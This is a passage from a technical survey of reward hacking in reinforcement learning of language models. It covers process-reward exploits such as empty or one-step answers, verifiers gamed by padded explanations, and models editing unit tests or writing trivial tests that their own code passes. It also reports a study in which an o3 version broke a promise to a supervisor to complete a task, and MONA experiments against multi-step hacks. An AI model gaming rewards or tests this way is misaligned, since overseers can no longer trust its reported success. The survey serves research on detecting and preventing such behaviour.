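A second exploit appeared in the PURE experiments with a different baseline, which subtracted the average score per step of the other answers in the group from every step in an answer. Suppose that average is 0.1, and two answers both have a total score of 0.6. After the subtraction, a two-step answer has 0.4 left, while a six-step answer has 0. The model learned to avoid the double line breaks that separate steps, so that a whole solution counted as one step. In one example, the task was to find a median of a triangle with sides of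 34, 34 and 32. The correct length is 30, but the model placed the triangle wrongly on a grid and gave √545 in a single-step solution.

This subtraction is not a valid baseline, because the total amount subtracted depends on how many steps the model writes. PURE's final version subtracts the same amount from every token's credit and calculates that amount only from the other answers.

The third exploit was to write almost nothing. Models replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the answer empty, and the scorer rated these replies highly. The researchers attribute the high scores to the scorer's input, which includes only the text up to the step being judged and so doesn't show that no solution will follow. Using the lowest step score as the value of the whole response probably contributed to the exploit too. A one-line reply with a score of 0.95 beats any solution whose worst step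 scores 0.9, whereas a longer solution would usually win if the step scores were summed.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse with a stronger scorer. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems. The only reward was the lowest step score from the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. Every answer was the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

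In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, policies also learned to give empty or nonsensical replies. In another run, these replies disappeared, but the policy then wrote its full solution as one long step. Hacking began later with a scorer trained without labels than with one trained on labels, but it still occurred.

### Training with and without verifiable rewards

With summed scores, PURE's training collapsed at step 25. Adding verifiable rewards, which check the final answer, did not prevent the collapse. By step 80, the models' average benchmark accuracy had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to around 30 percent.

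With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The researchers compared three kinds of reward: the scorer alone, a final-answer check alone, and the scorer plus a final-answer check on a tenth of the problems. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for the best saved version of each model.

| Model | Before training | Scorer only | Answer check only | Scorer plus 10% checks |
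|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training with the scorer also reached a given accuracy in only about 30 percent as many steps as training with the answer check alone. The combined method did best on all three models. Its largest lead was five points over the answer check, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That lead is less certain because about nine tenths of it comes from AMC23, a test of 40 problems, where the combined method solved nine more.

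Choosing the best saved version also leaves later training out of the results. In the scorer-only run, the scorer's rewards kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The researchers saw this kind of hacking in every scorer-only experiment, usually as empty or irrelevant replies. Checking the answers to 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to keep training stable, presumably because an empty reply earns no reward on those problems and the model can't distinguish them from the rest.

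Training also collapsed in a combined run on Qwen2.5-7B in which the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards. Long, highly repetitive answers that the final check accepted as correct first appeared at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. Setting the reward for such answers to zero did not help much, because the model began repeating itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed. The timing suggests that the accepted answers caused the collapse, but the doubled process rewards may have encouraged the repetition.

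### A video-editing agent that kept inspecting

Exploits of this kind also appear in recent agents, even when the trainer does not sum the step scores. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on film-trailer editing tasks: selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them, and finishing the sound and transitions. Depending on the task, the outcome reward came from a comparison with the real trailer, Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge, or both.

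Some runs also had a process reward. A second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each turn three times and gave +1 for useful new information or real progress, 0 for routine work and −1 for errors. The trainer compared each turn's average score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn number, multiplied the result by a weight of 0.5 and added it to the outcome credit. The weight stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates in one variant and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 in another.

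| Training | Overall score | Score on finishing tasks | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts stopped by a limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3 |
| Fixed process reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1 |
| Process reward faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent continued calling tools to gather evidence and often reached a limit on turns or text before delivering anything. On shot selection, it scored 0.482, down from 0.657 before training.

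Fading out the process reward removed most of this harm and kept some of the benefit. The agent still inspected more footage than it did with the outcome reward alone, and it scored highest on the finishing tasks, which take the most turns. Both variants shared their first 20 updates, so the difference comes from the later ones. However, Zhao and colleagues trained each variant only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

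PURE's minimum would not obviously have helped here, because each turn received only its own process score. The scoring rules are a more likely explanation. Another inspection can earn +1 if it finds something new, while routine file operations, such as saving the result, earn 0. The judge was also supposed to penalise repetition, but only when the agent issued exactly the same command three turns in a row and got the same output.

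### Is training without a scorer robust?

DeepSeek had already decided from experience to avoid learned rewards for reasoning tasks. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of the company's reasoning models, learned reward models are prone to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, whether they score whole answers or single steps. Retraining them takes compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek also objected to process reward models in particular because steps are hard to define in general reasoning and their correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels are unreliable and human labels don't scale.

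DeepSeek therefore rewarded reasoning with fixed rules that checked answers and format. It used learned reward models for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to hacking. PURE's results support this warning, but they also show that a process reward model can speed up learning if the trainer checks some of the final answers.

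Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *CAPO* that GRPO's reward depends little on auxiliary models or complex rules and is "thus robust against reward hacking". *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) similarly rates outcome rewards as the most resistant to hacking because they rely on ground truth.

The claim holds for flaws in a step scorer. Without one, the model gets no reward for "Thank you." or for a plan with no solution, and the video agent trained only on outcomes almost always finished. But the claim fails when the final verifier is flawed, as in *Countdown-Code*, where a model trained with GRPO alone learned to cheat the tests. The next section covers training against deliberately flawed verifiers, which tests this weakness directly.

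CAPO's own method also shows how a scorer can distort training. A large language model marks the wrong steps in each answer. Every token gets a reward of $C$ if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty $P$ if the token belongs to a wrong step. GRPO subtracts the group's average token reward. The best setting in Xie and colleagues' tests was $C = 2$ and $P = 1$. With $P = 5$, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write longer answers with higher rewards per token but lower accuracy. It scored 16.6 percent on AMC23, compared with 23.9 percent at $P = 1$.

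A small calculation suggests why. Suppose one answer in ten is correct and has no wrong steps, while 30 percent of the tokens in the other nine are in wrong steps. If all answers are the same length, the average token reward is $0.2 - 0.27P$.

| Penalty | Average token reward | Credit for a token in the correct answer | Credit for a harmless token in a failed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P = 1$ | −0.07 | 2.07 | 0.07 |
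| $P = 5$ | −1.15 | 3.15 | 1.15 |

A harmless token in a failed answer earns about 3 percent as much as a token in a correct answer when $P = 1$, but 37 percent as much when $P = 5$. At $P = 5$, the model can therefore gain a lot by filling failed answers with easy, correct statements.

### Which faults could return with rollout values

Real rollouts avoid the flaws of a learned scorer because every completion ends with the verifier's score. A scorer trained to predict the results of rollouts lacks this protection. Tiwari and colleagues also trained a policy on a process reward model from Skywork that estimates the chance of success. The reward was the model's estimate after the last step. It rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. When they rephrased the policy's answers to new problems without changing the mathematics, the average reward fell from 0.641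 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so about 43 percent of the gain came from style. With real rollouts, the value after the last step would have been the verifier's actual reward, which was 0 for nearly all of these answers.

Rollouts are subject to the verifier's errors, so the repetitive answers that the verifier accepted in PURE's combined run would still have received full credit.

The faults PURE describes in combining scores could also return, because they don't depend on where the scores come from. Summing the *values* after each step would again reward padding, as with the restated questions in the previous section. Summing the *changes* in value would avoid this.

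Subtracting a baseline at every step could also cause problems again, especially with greedy completions. When the trained policy completes its own prefixes by sampling, step advantages average zero, so subtracting their average does little harm. Greedy advantages generally don't average zero. In the pen problem, the greedy value of the prompt is 1 and the model succeeds 21.6 percent of the time, so the advantages in an answer sum to −0.784 on average, or about −0.26 per step. Subtracting this negative average would add about 0.26 to the credit for each step, so the model would learn to write too many steps, whereas PURE's model learned to write too few.

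Empty replies should not return if the trainer gives a finished answer its actual reward. If the trainer instead removed the end marker and let the completing policy continue after "Thank you.", the policy could still solve the problem, and the empty reply would again get a high value.

If a trainer applied PURE's remedy to rollout values, the model could get no credit for repairing a mistake. Taking the minimum makes sense for correctness scores, since one wrong step can invalidate a solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the same principle to train a scorer. But a low rollout value may only mean that the model has reached a difficult point. If a mistake lowers the value to 0.1 and the model then repairs it, the mistake is credited with 0.1 and the repair with nothing, because the repair comes after the worst step.

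Greedy values make this worse, as in the coding task. In the trap version, greedy completion fails once the model starts to design an algorithm, so the value of that step is 0. Every honest answer therefore has a minimum of 0, even if it passes the tests. Answers that special-case the tests have a greedy value of 1 after every step, so only they receive credit. This remains true in the variant where special-casing takes two choices. Answers that begin by reading the tests would receive 0.36 on average in that variant and honest ones 0, although the honest route scores higher under the verifier alone, at 0.405 against 0.36.

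## Training against deliberately flawed verifiers

Training without a step scorer still depends on the final verifier. Researchers can test how this critic-free training responds to a flawed verifier by adding the flaw deliberately and keeping an exact score for comparison. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a task in which a program can compute both the correct answer and the correct explanation.

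### Explanations with an exact answer key

The model reads an access-control policy, a request and the decision to allow or block the request, then explains the decision in two to four sentences. Each policy is an ordered list of rules. A request has ten features, such as the user's role, the target domain and whether the data include credentials, and these can combine in 124,416 ways. A program can check every combination to find the smallest sets of features that determine the decision regardless of the other features.

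Suppose a policy blocks a request because it sends credentials to a public website, and those two features are the only smallest set sufficient for that decision. The exact reward for an explanation is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of necessary features that it cites), minus penalties for excessive length or a misstated decision. An explanation that cites only these two features scores 1. One that cites all ten features of the request has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, so it scores 0.33.

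Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven flawed versions of this verifier:

- The outcome-only version checks only whether the text states the right decision.
- The sufficiency check tests whether the cited features settle the decision, so it gives 1 to both explanations in the example.
- The recall-only version also ignores irrelevant citations.
- The noisy version randomly misreads which features the text cites.
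- The coarse version treats related features as interchangeable.
- The outdated version uses a policy with one rule missing.
- The last version has a language model, instead of a fixed program, identify the cited features.

Before training, they audited the verifiers on prepared explanations of 60 requests. Some explanations were accurate, some cited every feature, and some gave only the decision. For pairs with different exact scores, they measured how often a verifier scored the worse explanation higher, counting ties as half. This *selection error* is 0 for a perfect verifier and 0.5 for one that chooses at random, and it can be measured without a trained policy. They also recorded whether each verifier was optimistic (scoring too high on average) or pessimistic.

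### Four outcomes

The model was Qwen3-4B, already trained on example explanations. In each of 150 steps, it sampled eight explanations of one decision, and the trainer compared each explanation's score with the group's average. The exact verifier also scored every sample, but its scores did not affect the updates. On held-out policies, the model's score from the exact verifier was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

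| Verifier used in training | Selection error before training | Steps without a learning signal | Final exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency check | 0.208 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.043 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.143 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.308 | 0 | 0.641 |
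| Coarse features | 0.030 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | 0.023 to 0.042 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | not measured | 26 | 0.865 |

With the sufficiency check, the model learned to pad its explanations with extra features. In the first run, the proxy score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One late explanation cited eight features, only three of which mattered, and received a proxy score of 1.00 and an exact score of 0.55. The word count of the explanations fell slightly, so monitoring length alone would have missed the padding. The recall-only verifier produced the same behaviour.

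The model learned almost nothing from outcome-only reward. The prompt already contains the decision, so nearly every explanation states it correctly and earns the full reward. In 137 of 150 steps, all eight scores were equal and the trainer made no update.

Random noise in the verifier diluted learning. At 5 percent noise the model still improved, but at 15 and 30 percent it ended below its starting score. The 30 percent run finished slightly below the first sufficiency run, so final quality alone can't distinguish dilution from hacking. The training logs can be used to distinguish them, because the noisy verifier scored explanations lower than they deserved, while the sufficiency check gave near-perfect scores.

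Flaws that mostly preserved the ranking of the explanations did little or no harm. The outdated verifier gave the two models trained against it only 0.62 and 0.46 at the end of training, although their exact scores were above 0.8. Training compares answers within a group, so a verifier can get the level of every score wrong and still favour the right answers. However, one of the two runs with coarse features scored 0.065 lower than exact training, slightly more than the 0.05 limit the researchers had set for "harmless".

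None of these runs used rollouts or step values, so the padding came from ordinary group-relative training with a verifier that rewards an exploit.

### What did not replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the runs in a formula. The damage is the final exact score after exact training minus the final exact score after training with the flawed verifier:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u.$$

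Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps with a learning signal. The fitted $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the measured damage was 0.204. This is a fit to known results, because the selection errors come from a second audit done after those runs.

With the same constants, the formula did not predict damage accurately in new runs. The researchers rewrote the trainer in another framework and varied the model, the numerical precision and the number of trainable weights. In the first repetition, the formula predicted damage of 0.311 from the sufficiency check, but the measured damage was 0.084. Across ten repetitions, measured damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. None of the explanations they tested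 accounts for the difference.

The predicted direction held up better. The sufficiency check did damage in all ten repetitions, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error. The damage also depended on the starting model. With Phi-3.5-mini, learning from examples for longer raised the damage from 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087. The audit therefore seems useful for predicting the kind of failure but not its size.

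Training on nine real public policies could not settle the question because the task was too easy. Even with the exact verifier, 85 of 150 steps gave no signal. The model that had learned to pad on the artificial policies also padded on five other real ones, citing nearly every relevant feature along with many irrelevant ones. It had the highest average score of the six models compared, 0.779, because citing irrelevant features lowers the score only slightly on those policies.

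### One rewarded answer in a group of eight

GRPO's arithmetic explains both the lost steps and the strong push that a rare hack can receive. Suppose $k$ of $K$ answers pass and receive 1, while the rest receive 0. GRPO subtracts the mean, $k/K$, and divides by the standard deviation, so each passing answer gets a weight of

$$\frac{1-k/K}{\sqrt{(k/K)(1-k/K)}} = \sqrt{\frac{K-k}{k}},$$

and each failing answer gets $-\sqrt{k/(K-k)}$. For a group of eight, the weights are as follows.

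| Answers that pass | Weight of each pass | Weight of each failure | Weight of each pass without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

These figures use the population standard deviation, as in the formula from *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Some trainers use the sample standard deviation, which lowers 2.65 to 2.47.

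The weight depends only on how many of the eight answers in a group pass, so a hack that is the only passing answer gets 2.65, the same as an honest solution would. If six honest answers also pass, the hack gets 0.38. Training therefore reinforces a hack most strongly on problems that the model can rarely solve honestly. But the model has to find the hack first, and if it uses the hack in one answer out of a hundred, only about 8 percent of groups will contain it.

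Rescaling also changes how much rare successes count compared with common ones. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that the push from a prompt with pass rate $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$ under RLOO and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO. A prompt with a 1 percent pass rate therefore gets 4 percent as strong a push as one with a 50 percent pass rate under RLOO, and 20 percent as strong under GRPO. In groups of eight, the GRPO figure is only about 6 percent, because most groups for the 1 percent prompt contain no success. Lambert notes that dropping the rescaling may hurt where the model needs to learn from problems that only one sample solves. Rescaling also gives more weight to a hack when it is the only sample that passes.

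For a model to learn an exploit, the exploit must also earn reward reliably. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted systematic errors in a verifier for simple tasks. The effects ranged from slower learning to collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict the outcome. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that in these experiments accuracy ended at 0.6 percent when the verifier accepted any answer containing "python", compared with 85.6 percent under a correct verifier. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

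Once every answer uses a hack, the weights are all zero. An honest answer among seven hacks also passes, so it gets no more credit than they do, and training does not push the model back toward honest work. RLOO has the same limitation. In a language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues, verifier reward rose while correctness fell. The learning signal fades as the pass rate nears 100 percent. If 99 percent of the answers to every prompt pass, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain only passes and give no signal.

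Estimating step values from rollouts would not help at that point either, because when a model hacks the verifier from every prefix, every prefix gets a value of 1.

### Why withdrawing the reward may not be enough

The same arithmetic can prevent a trainer from correcting a hack. Suppose the only passing answers in a group are hacks, and a stricter check catches them all. If the trainer gives them the same reward as a failure, all rewards are equal and the group produces no update, so nothing discourages the hack. Xiaomi's rule of resetting the reward for confirmed hacks to zero therefore discourages a hack only if another answer in the group keeps a higher reward.

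Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove that a larger penalty can exactly reverse the weights in such a group. If a pass earns $a$ and a failure earns $b$, a caught hack must receive $2b-a$, which is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it.

They tested this on programming problems, starting from a version of Qwen3-4B that hacked in about 24 percent of its answers. They rechecked about a third of the passing answers with a complete test suite. When they penalised the hacks they found and rechecked the groups with the fewest passes first, hacking fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty but groups in random order, 36 to 52 percent of answers were still hacks late in training. When they withdrew the reward without adding a penalty, starting with the low-pass groups was no better than random order. The first two conditions differed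 only in which hacks the trainer penalised, so these runs directly support the arithmetic.

### Rubrics with a weak or strong judge

Rubric-based training lets researchers track exploitation as it develops. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a list of weighted criteria, and a language model, either the weak marker (GPT-4o-mini) or the strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), marked each criterion as met or not. Three frontier models from different companies marked the same answers for comparison, but their marks were not used in training.

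Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training marker had begun to credit since the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three comparison models rejected. With the weak marker, it rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones. With the strong marker, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 percent on scientific ones, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise on medical questions under the weak marker.

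The exploitation rate can rise even if the model is not learning to fool the marker. As real improvements run out, errors make up a larger share of new credits even if the marker errs as often as before. But the weak marker's scores also kept climbing after the comparison scores had levelled off, which suggests that undeserved credit was accumulating. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak marker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong marker was still improving at the end.

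Most of the errors were simple. In about a third of them, the marker accepted an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion. In another third, it credited something that the answer only implied or left out. The strong marker made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

Accurate marking did not fix the rubrics, which mostly rewarded coverage. The model trained with the strong marker covered more points than the original model, but its answers were less accurate, concise and relevant. Judges who did not see the rubric preferred the original model's answers. Better credit for individual steps would not add the missing criteria to the rubrics either.

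### Models that follow the grader

Training on a flawed verifier may also affect behaviour on tasks where that flaw is absent. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents claiming that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Any difference in the copies' behaviour then shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

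They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needs the tool to complete a programming task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task and 9 percent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

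The part of the study closest to a flawed verifier used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both had learned to edit unit-test files because their training rewarded any solution that passed. The fine-tuning documents this time concerned a harmless choice of coding style and never mentioned the exploits the models had learned. The original gpt-oss-120b used a style 33 percentage points more often when the grader supposedly preferred it than when the preferences were reversed. In the version trained to hack, the difference was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, training to hack raised the difference only from 2 to 15 points.

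If these results hold more widely, a model can learn to look for whatever a verifier rewards rather than only repeat one exploit. A credit method that makes the model learn one exploit sooner might then also affect its behavior on other tasks. The evidence is still thin, because the o3 result comes from a single training run, most of the tests were short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

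### The missing comparison of credit methods

None of these experiments shows whether estimating step values from a model's own rollouts makes reward hacking worse. They vary the verifier, how the trainer corrects it, or the model's beliefs about it, but not the step-value estimator. No published study appears to hold a flawed verifier fixed and compare credit assigned from outcomes alone, from sampled rollouts and from greedy rollouts. Gupta and Joshi sort the results in their survey by type of verifier and error, and call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under group-relative training the largest gap.

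In the closest comparison, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images, using a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. Across three model sizes, 48 to 53 percent of answers were hacks after GRPO and 67 to 68 percent after RLOO. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2 percent for the smallest model to 45.5 percent for the largest.

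This result may reflect the size of the rewards more than the quality of the credit. A lone refusal in a group of eight gets a weight of 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. With ordinary rewards of 1 and 0, RLOO would give it a weight of only 1, so the order of the two methods might reverse. The optimiser can cancel part of such a difference in scale. Either way, all three methods base the credit for every token in an answer on the same final reward.

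Two other comparisons involve trained step scorers. *Stop Summation* reports that four ways of computing advantages gave similar results until about training step 150. *VeriGate* (2026) finds less hacking when training uses the scorer only where the verifier gives no signal.

Arunkumar and colleagues' task would suit the missing experiment. Its explanations are at most 220 tokens long, so rollouts after each sentence would take little compute, and the exact verifier could measure the damage in every sample. Under the sufficiency check, sampled rollouts should favour padding, as outcome-only credit does, but with less noise, so the padding might appear sooner. Greedy rollouts could behave differently, because if the greedy explanation already cites enough features to settle the decision, its value is 1 from the start and adding more features would not raise it.

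## Myopic optimization, which blocks credit from later outcomes

In the runs with flawed verifiers, all the tokens of an answer shared the credit for its final score. An early step can therefore earn credit for a hack that the model completes later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) proposes a way to prevent this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method trains each step on that step's own reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be, and never on what happens afterwards.

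The method targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which at least two steps are necessary for the high reward and neither is sufficient alone.

### The missing term

Let $r(s_{t-1},a_t)$ be the reward for step $a_t$ itself. In the earlier examples, it was zero for every step except the last. When training compares the steps a model could take from the same prefix, it favours those for which the following quantity is high:

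$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary training:}\quad & r(s_{t-1},a_t) + V^{\pi}(s_t)\\
\text{Sampled rollouts:}\quad & r(s_{t-1},a_t) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k\\
\text{MONA:}\quad & r(s_{t-1},a_t) + r^{A}(s_{t-1},a_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s_t)$ and $R_k$ count only reward earned after the step. Rollouts estimate the future-value term, which MONA replaces with the overseer's approval $r^A$. This approval can reflect later outcomes only as far as the overseer can foresee them.

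Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that this objective gives the model no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The model still has an incentive to influence the approval.

### Easy tests and trivial code

In the programming experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first read a short Python problem and wrote ten tests for it. In a second step, it wrote code that had to pass those tests. The training set contained 649 problems and the evaluation set 500. Each problem also had ten to twenty separate tests that the model never saw.

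A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rated each test from the first step. A test scored 1 if its input was valid and its expected output was correct, and 0.3 if only one of these was true. The average score had a tenth of the weight of the code reward. The code reward was the share of the model's own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character. The rating did not depend on whether the tests covered the problem, so ten copies of one correct test could get the maximum score.

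Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the later reward for the code. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both models were writing better code, but the model from ordinary training was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. By about step 500, ordinary training had produced an obvious hack. For a problem about sorting a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. Later, it switched to code that returned a constant.

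Ordinary training reached a higher training reward, but MONA's code did better on the hidden tests, so avoiding the hack did not reduce legitimate performance here.

However, the set-up made the overseer's job fairly easy. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers instructed the model under training to act as a bad programmer, which left it room to improve. The copy that rated the tests did not get this instruction. The ratings also did not reward variety, so the MONA model probably kept writing varied tests because it already did so before training and nothing in the training discouraged it. A model that wrote easy tests from the start might have kept doing so too.

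### Blocking the camera

The second experiment uses a small grid world where an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it can get both boxes into the hole. The training reward is 1 per box, minus 0.01 per move, for at most 50 moves. The true reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. Ignoring the move penalty, the hack earns a training reward of 2 and a true reward of 0, while the intended behaviour earns 1 on both.

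Farquhar and colleagues simulated a perfect overseer by calculating the best policy for the true reward and using its values as approval. They used PPO to train ten agents with each method. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from the released data and then tried overseers that had to learn what to approve.

| Training | Hacked (%) | Behaved as intended (%) |
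|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 7.7 |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0.0 | 11.9 |

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The policy unlearned this hack in about as many steps as it had needed to learn the task from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a hack the agent already knows, as well as steer the agent away from discovering it.

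Myopic optimization reduces legitimate performance when the approval is poor or missing. Only the push that drops a box into the hole earns a positive reward, so an agent that looks one move ahead has no reason to make the earlier moves. Without approval, the agent could learn the task only with a longer horizon, which also counts rewards from several later moves. Noisy approval required a longer horizon too, and this made camera-blocking more likely. The horizon could be longer before the hack appeared when blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, but a developer would rarely know in advance how many steps an unknown hack takes.

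Heath's overseer used two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other hacking, and took the difference between their predictions as the approval. The 11.9 percent result comes from a run of 1,536 PPO steps, whereas the original runs took about a million, and Heath ran most configurations with only one seed. An agent that rarely succeeds has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. That row does show how much the 99.9 percent result depended on an overseer with the right behaviour already built in.

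### Approval calculated from rollouts

In a third experiment, a two-step decision task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by having a frozen model finish the task and scoring the result, and multi-step hacking returned. Training was still formally myopic, because each step's only reward was its own approval score. But that score depended on how the task turned out, so a step could earn approval by setting up a hack for the frozen model to complete.

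This is the closest published evidence on reward hacking under rollout-based step credit. The approval had the same form as the immediate credit in earlier sections, with a separate model completing the rollouts. Immediate credit therefore isn't myopic in MONA's sense, even though it ignores the credit of later steps. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude step rewards derived from outcomes, citing *Math-Shepherd* as an example. But their test compared rollout approval with an overseer's judgement, not with ordinary outcome reward, so it does not show that rollouts make hacking worse than ordinary training does.

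"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" ranks six ways of constructing approval from safest to least safe. At the safe end, an overseer predicts whether a step would help them finish the task themselves. The fifth method has the AI complete the task in a simulator, and the sixth uses the real outcome. The paper predicts that a perfect simulator would create incentives similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. For a text-only task with an automatic verifier, a rollout from the prefix is close to a perfect simulator, so self-estimated credit belongs near the unsafe end.

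MONA also overlaps mathematically with the rollout algorithm. Farquhar and colleagues use the policy-improvement theorem to prove that if the approval equals the value of an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. MONA then selects the same step as the rollout algorithm would with the expert as the completing policy. The protection must therefore come from how the overseer arrives at the approval value. An overseer who predicts the value gives no credit for a hack they can't foresee, whereas a rollout measures the reward from that hack and passes it back to the earlier step.

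### Credit for preparing a hack

In a simplified version of the test-writing task, the model can write thorough tests or easy ones, all of them correct, so both kinds get the same rating. Its code then passes with probability 0.5 after thorough tests and 0.9 after easy ones. Rollouts from the two prefixes give the easy tests 0.4 more credit on average, while MONA gives both kinds the same credit.

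Rollouts also show this difference more reliably than single outcomes do. If a trainer compares one answer of each kind, the answer with easy tests scores higher only 45 percent of the time, and the two tie half the time. With nine rollouts from each prefix, the easy tests score higher 96 percent of the time. As the model gets better at exploiting easy tests, their value rises, and fresh rollouts immediately include this increase in the estimated value of the test-writing step.

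Sampled rollouts arguably change only the speed of learning and not its direction, because ordinary outcome reward gives the same credit on average, as the coding task showed. The test-writing experiment supports this view, since the model learned the hack under ordinary training, without fresh completions from each prefix. The gain in speed is also smaller than it appears from the percentages. Nine rollouts from each prefix take 18 completions, and 18 ordinary answers would reduce the noise about as much if half of them began with easy tests. Rollouts help more when the preparatory step is rare, since the trainer gets nine scores instead of one each time the step occurs.

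The objection holds when the trained policy samples its own completions. If a frozen model or a greedy copy samples them instead, easy tests could get more credit than the trained model's own use of the hack would justify, as with the hacking prover earlier.

### Hacks within one step and mistaken approval

MONA does not discourage hacks that fit into a single step. In a blog post about the work, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the model sometimes wrote code that special-cased every test in a long chain of conditions. The length penalty in their set-up discouraged this, but MONA itself did not.

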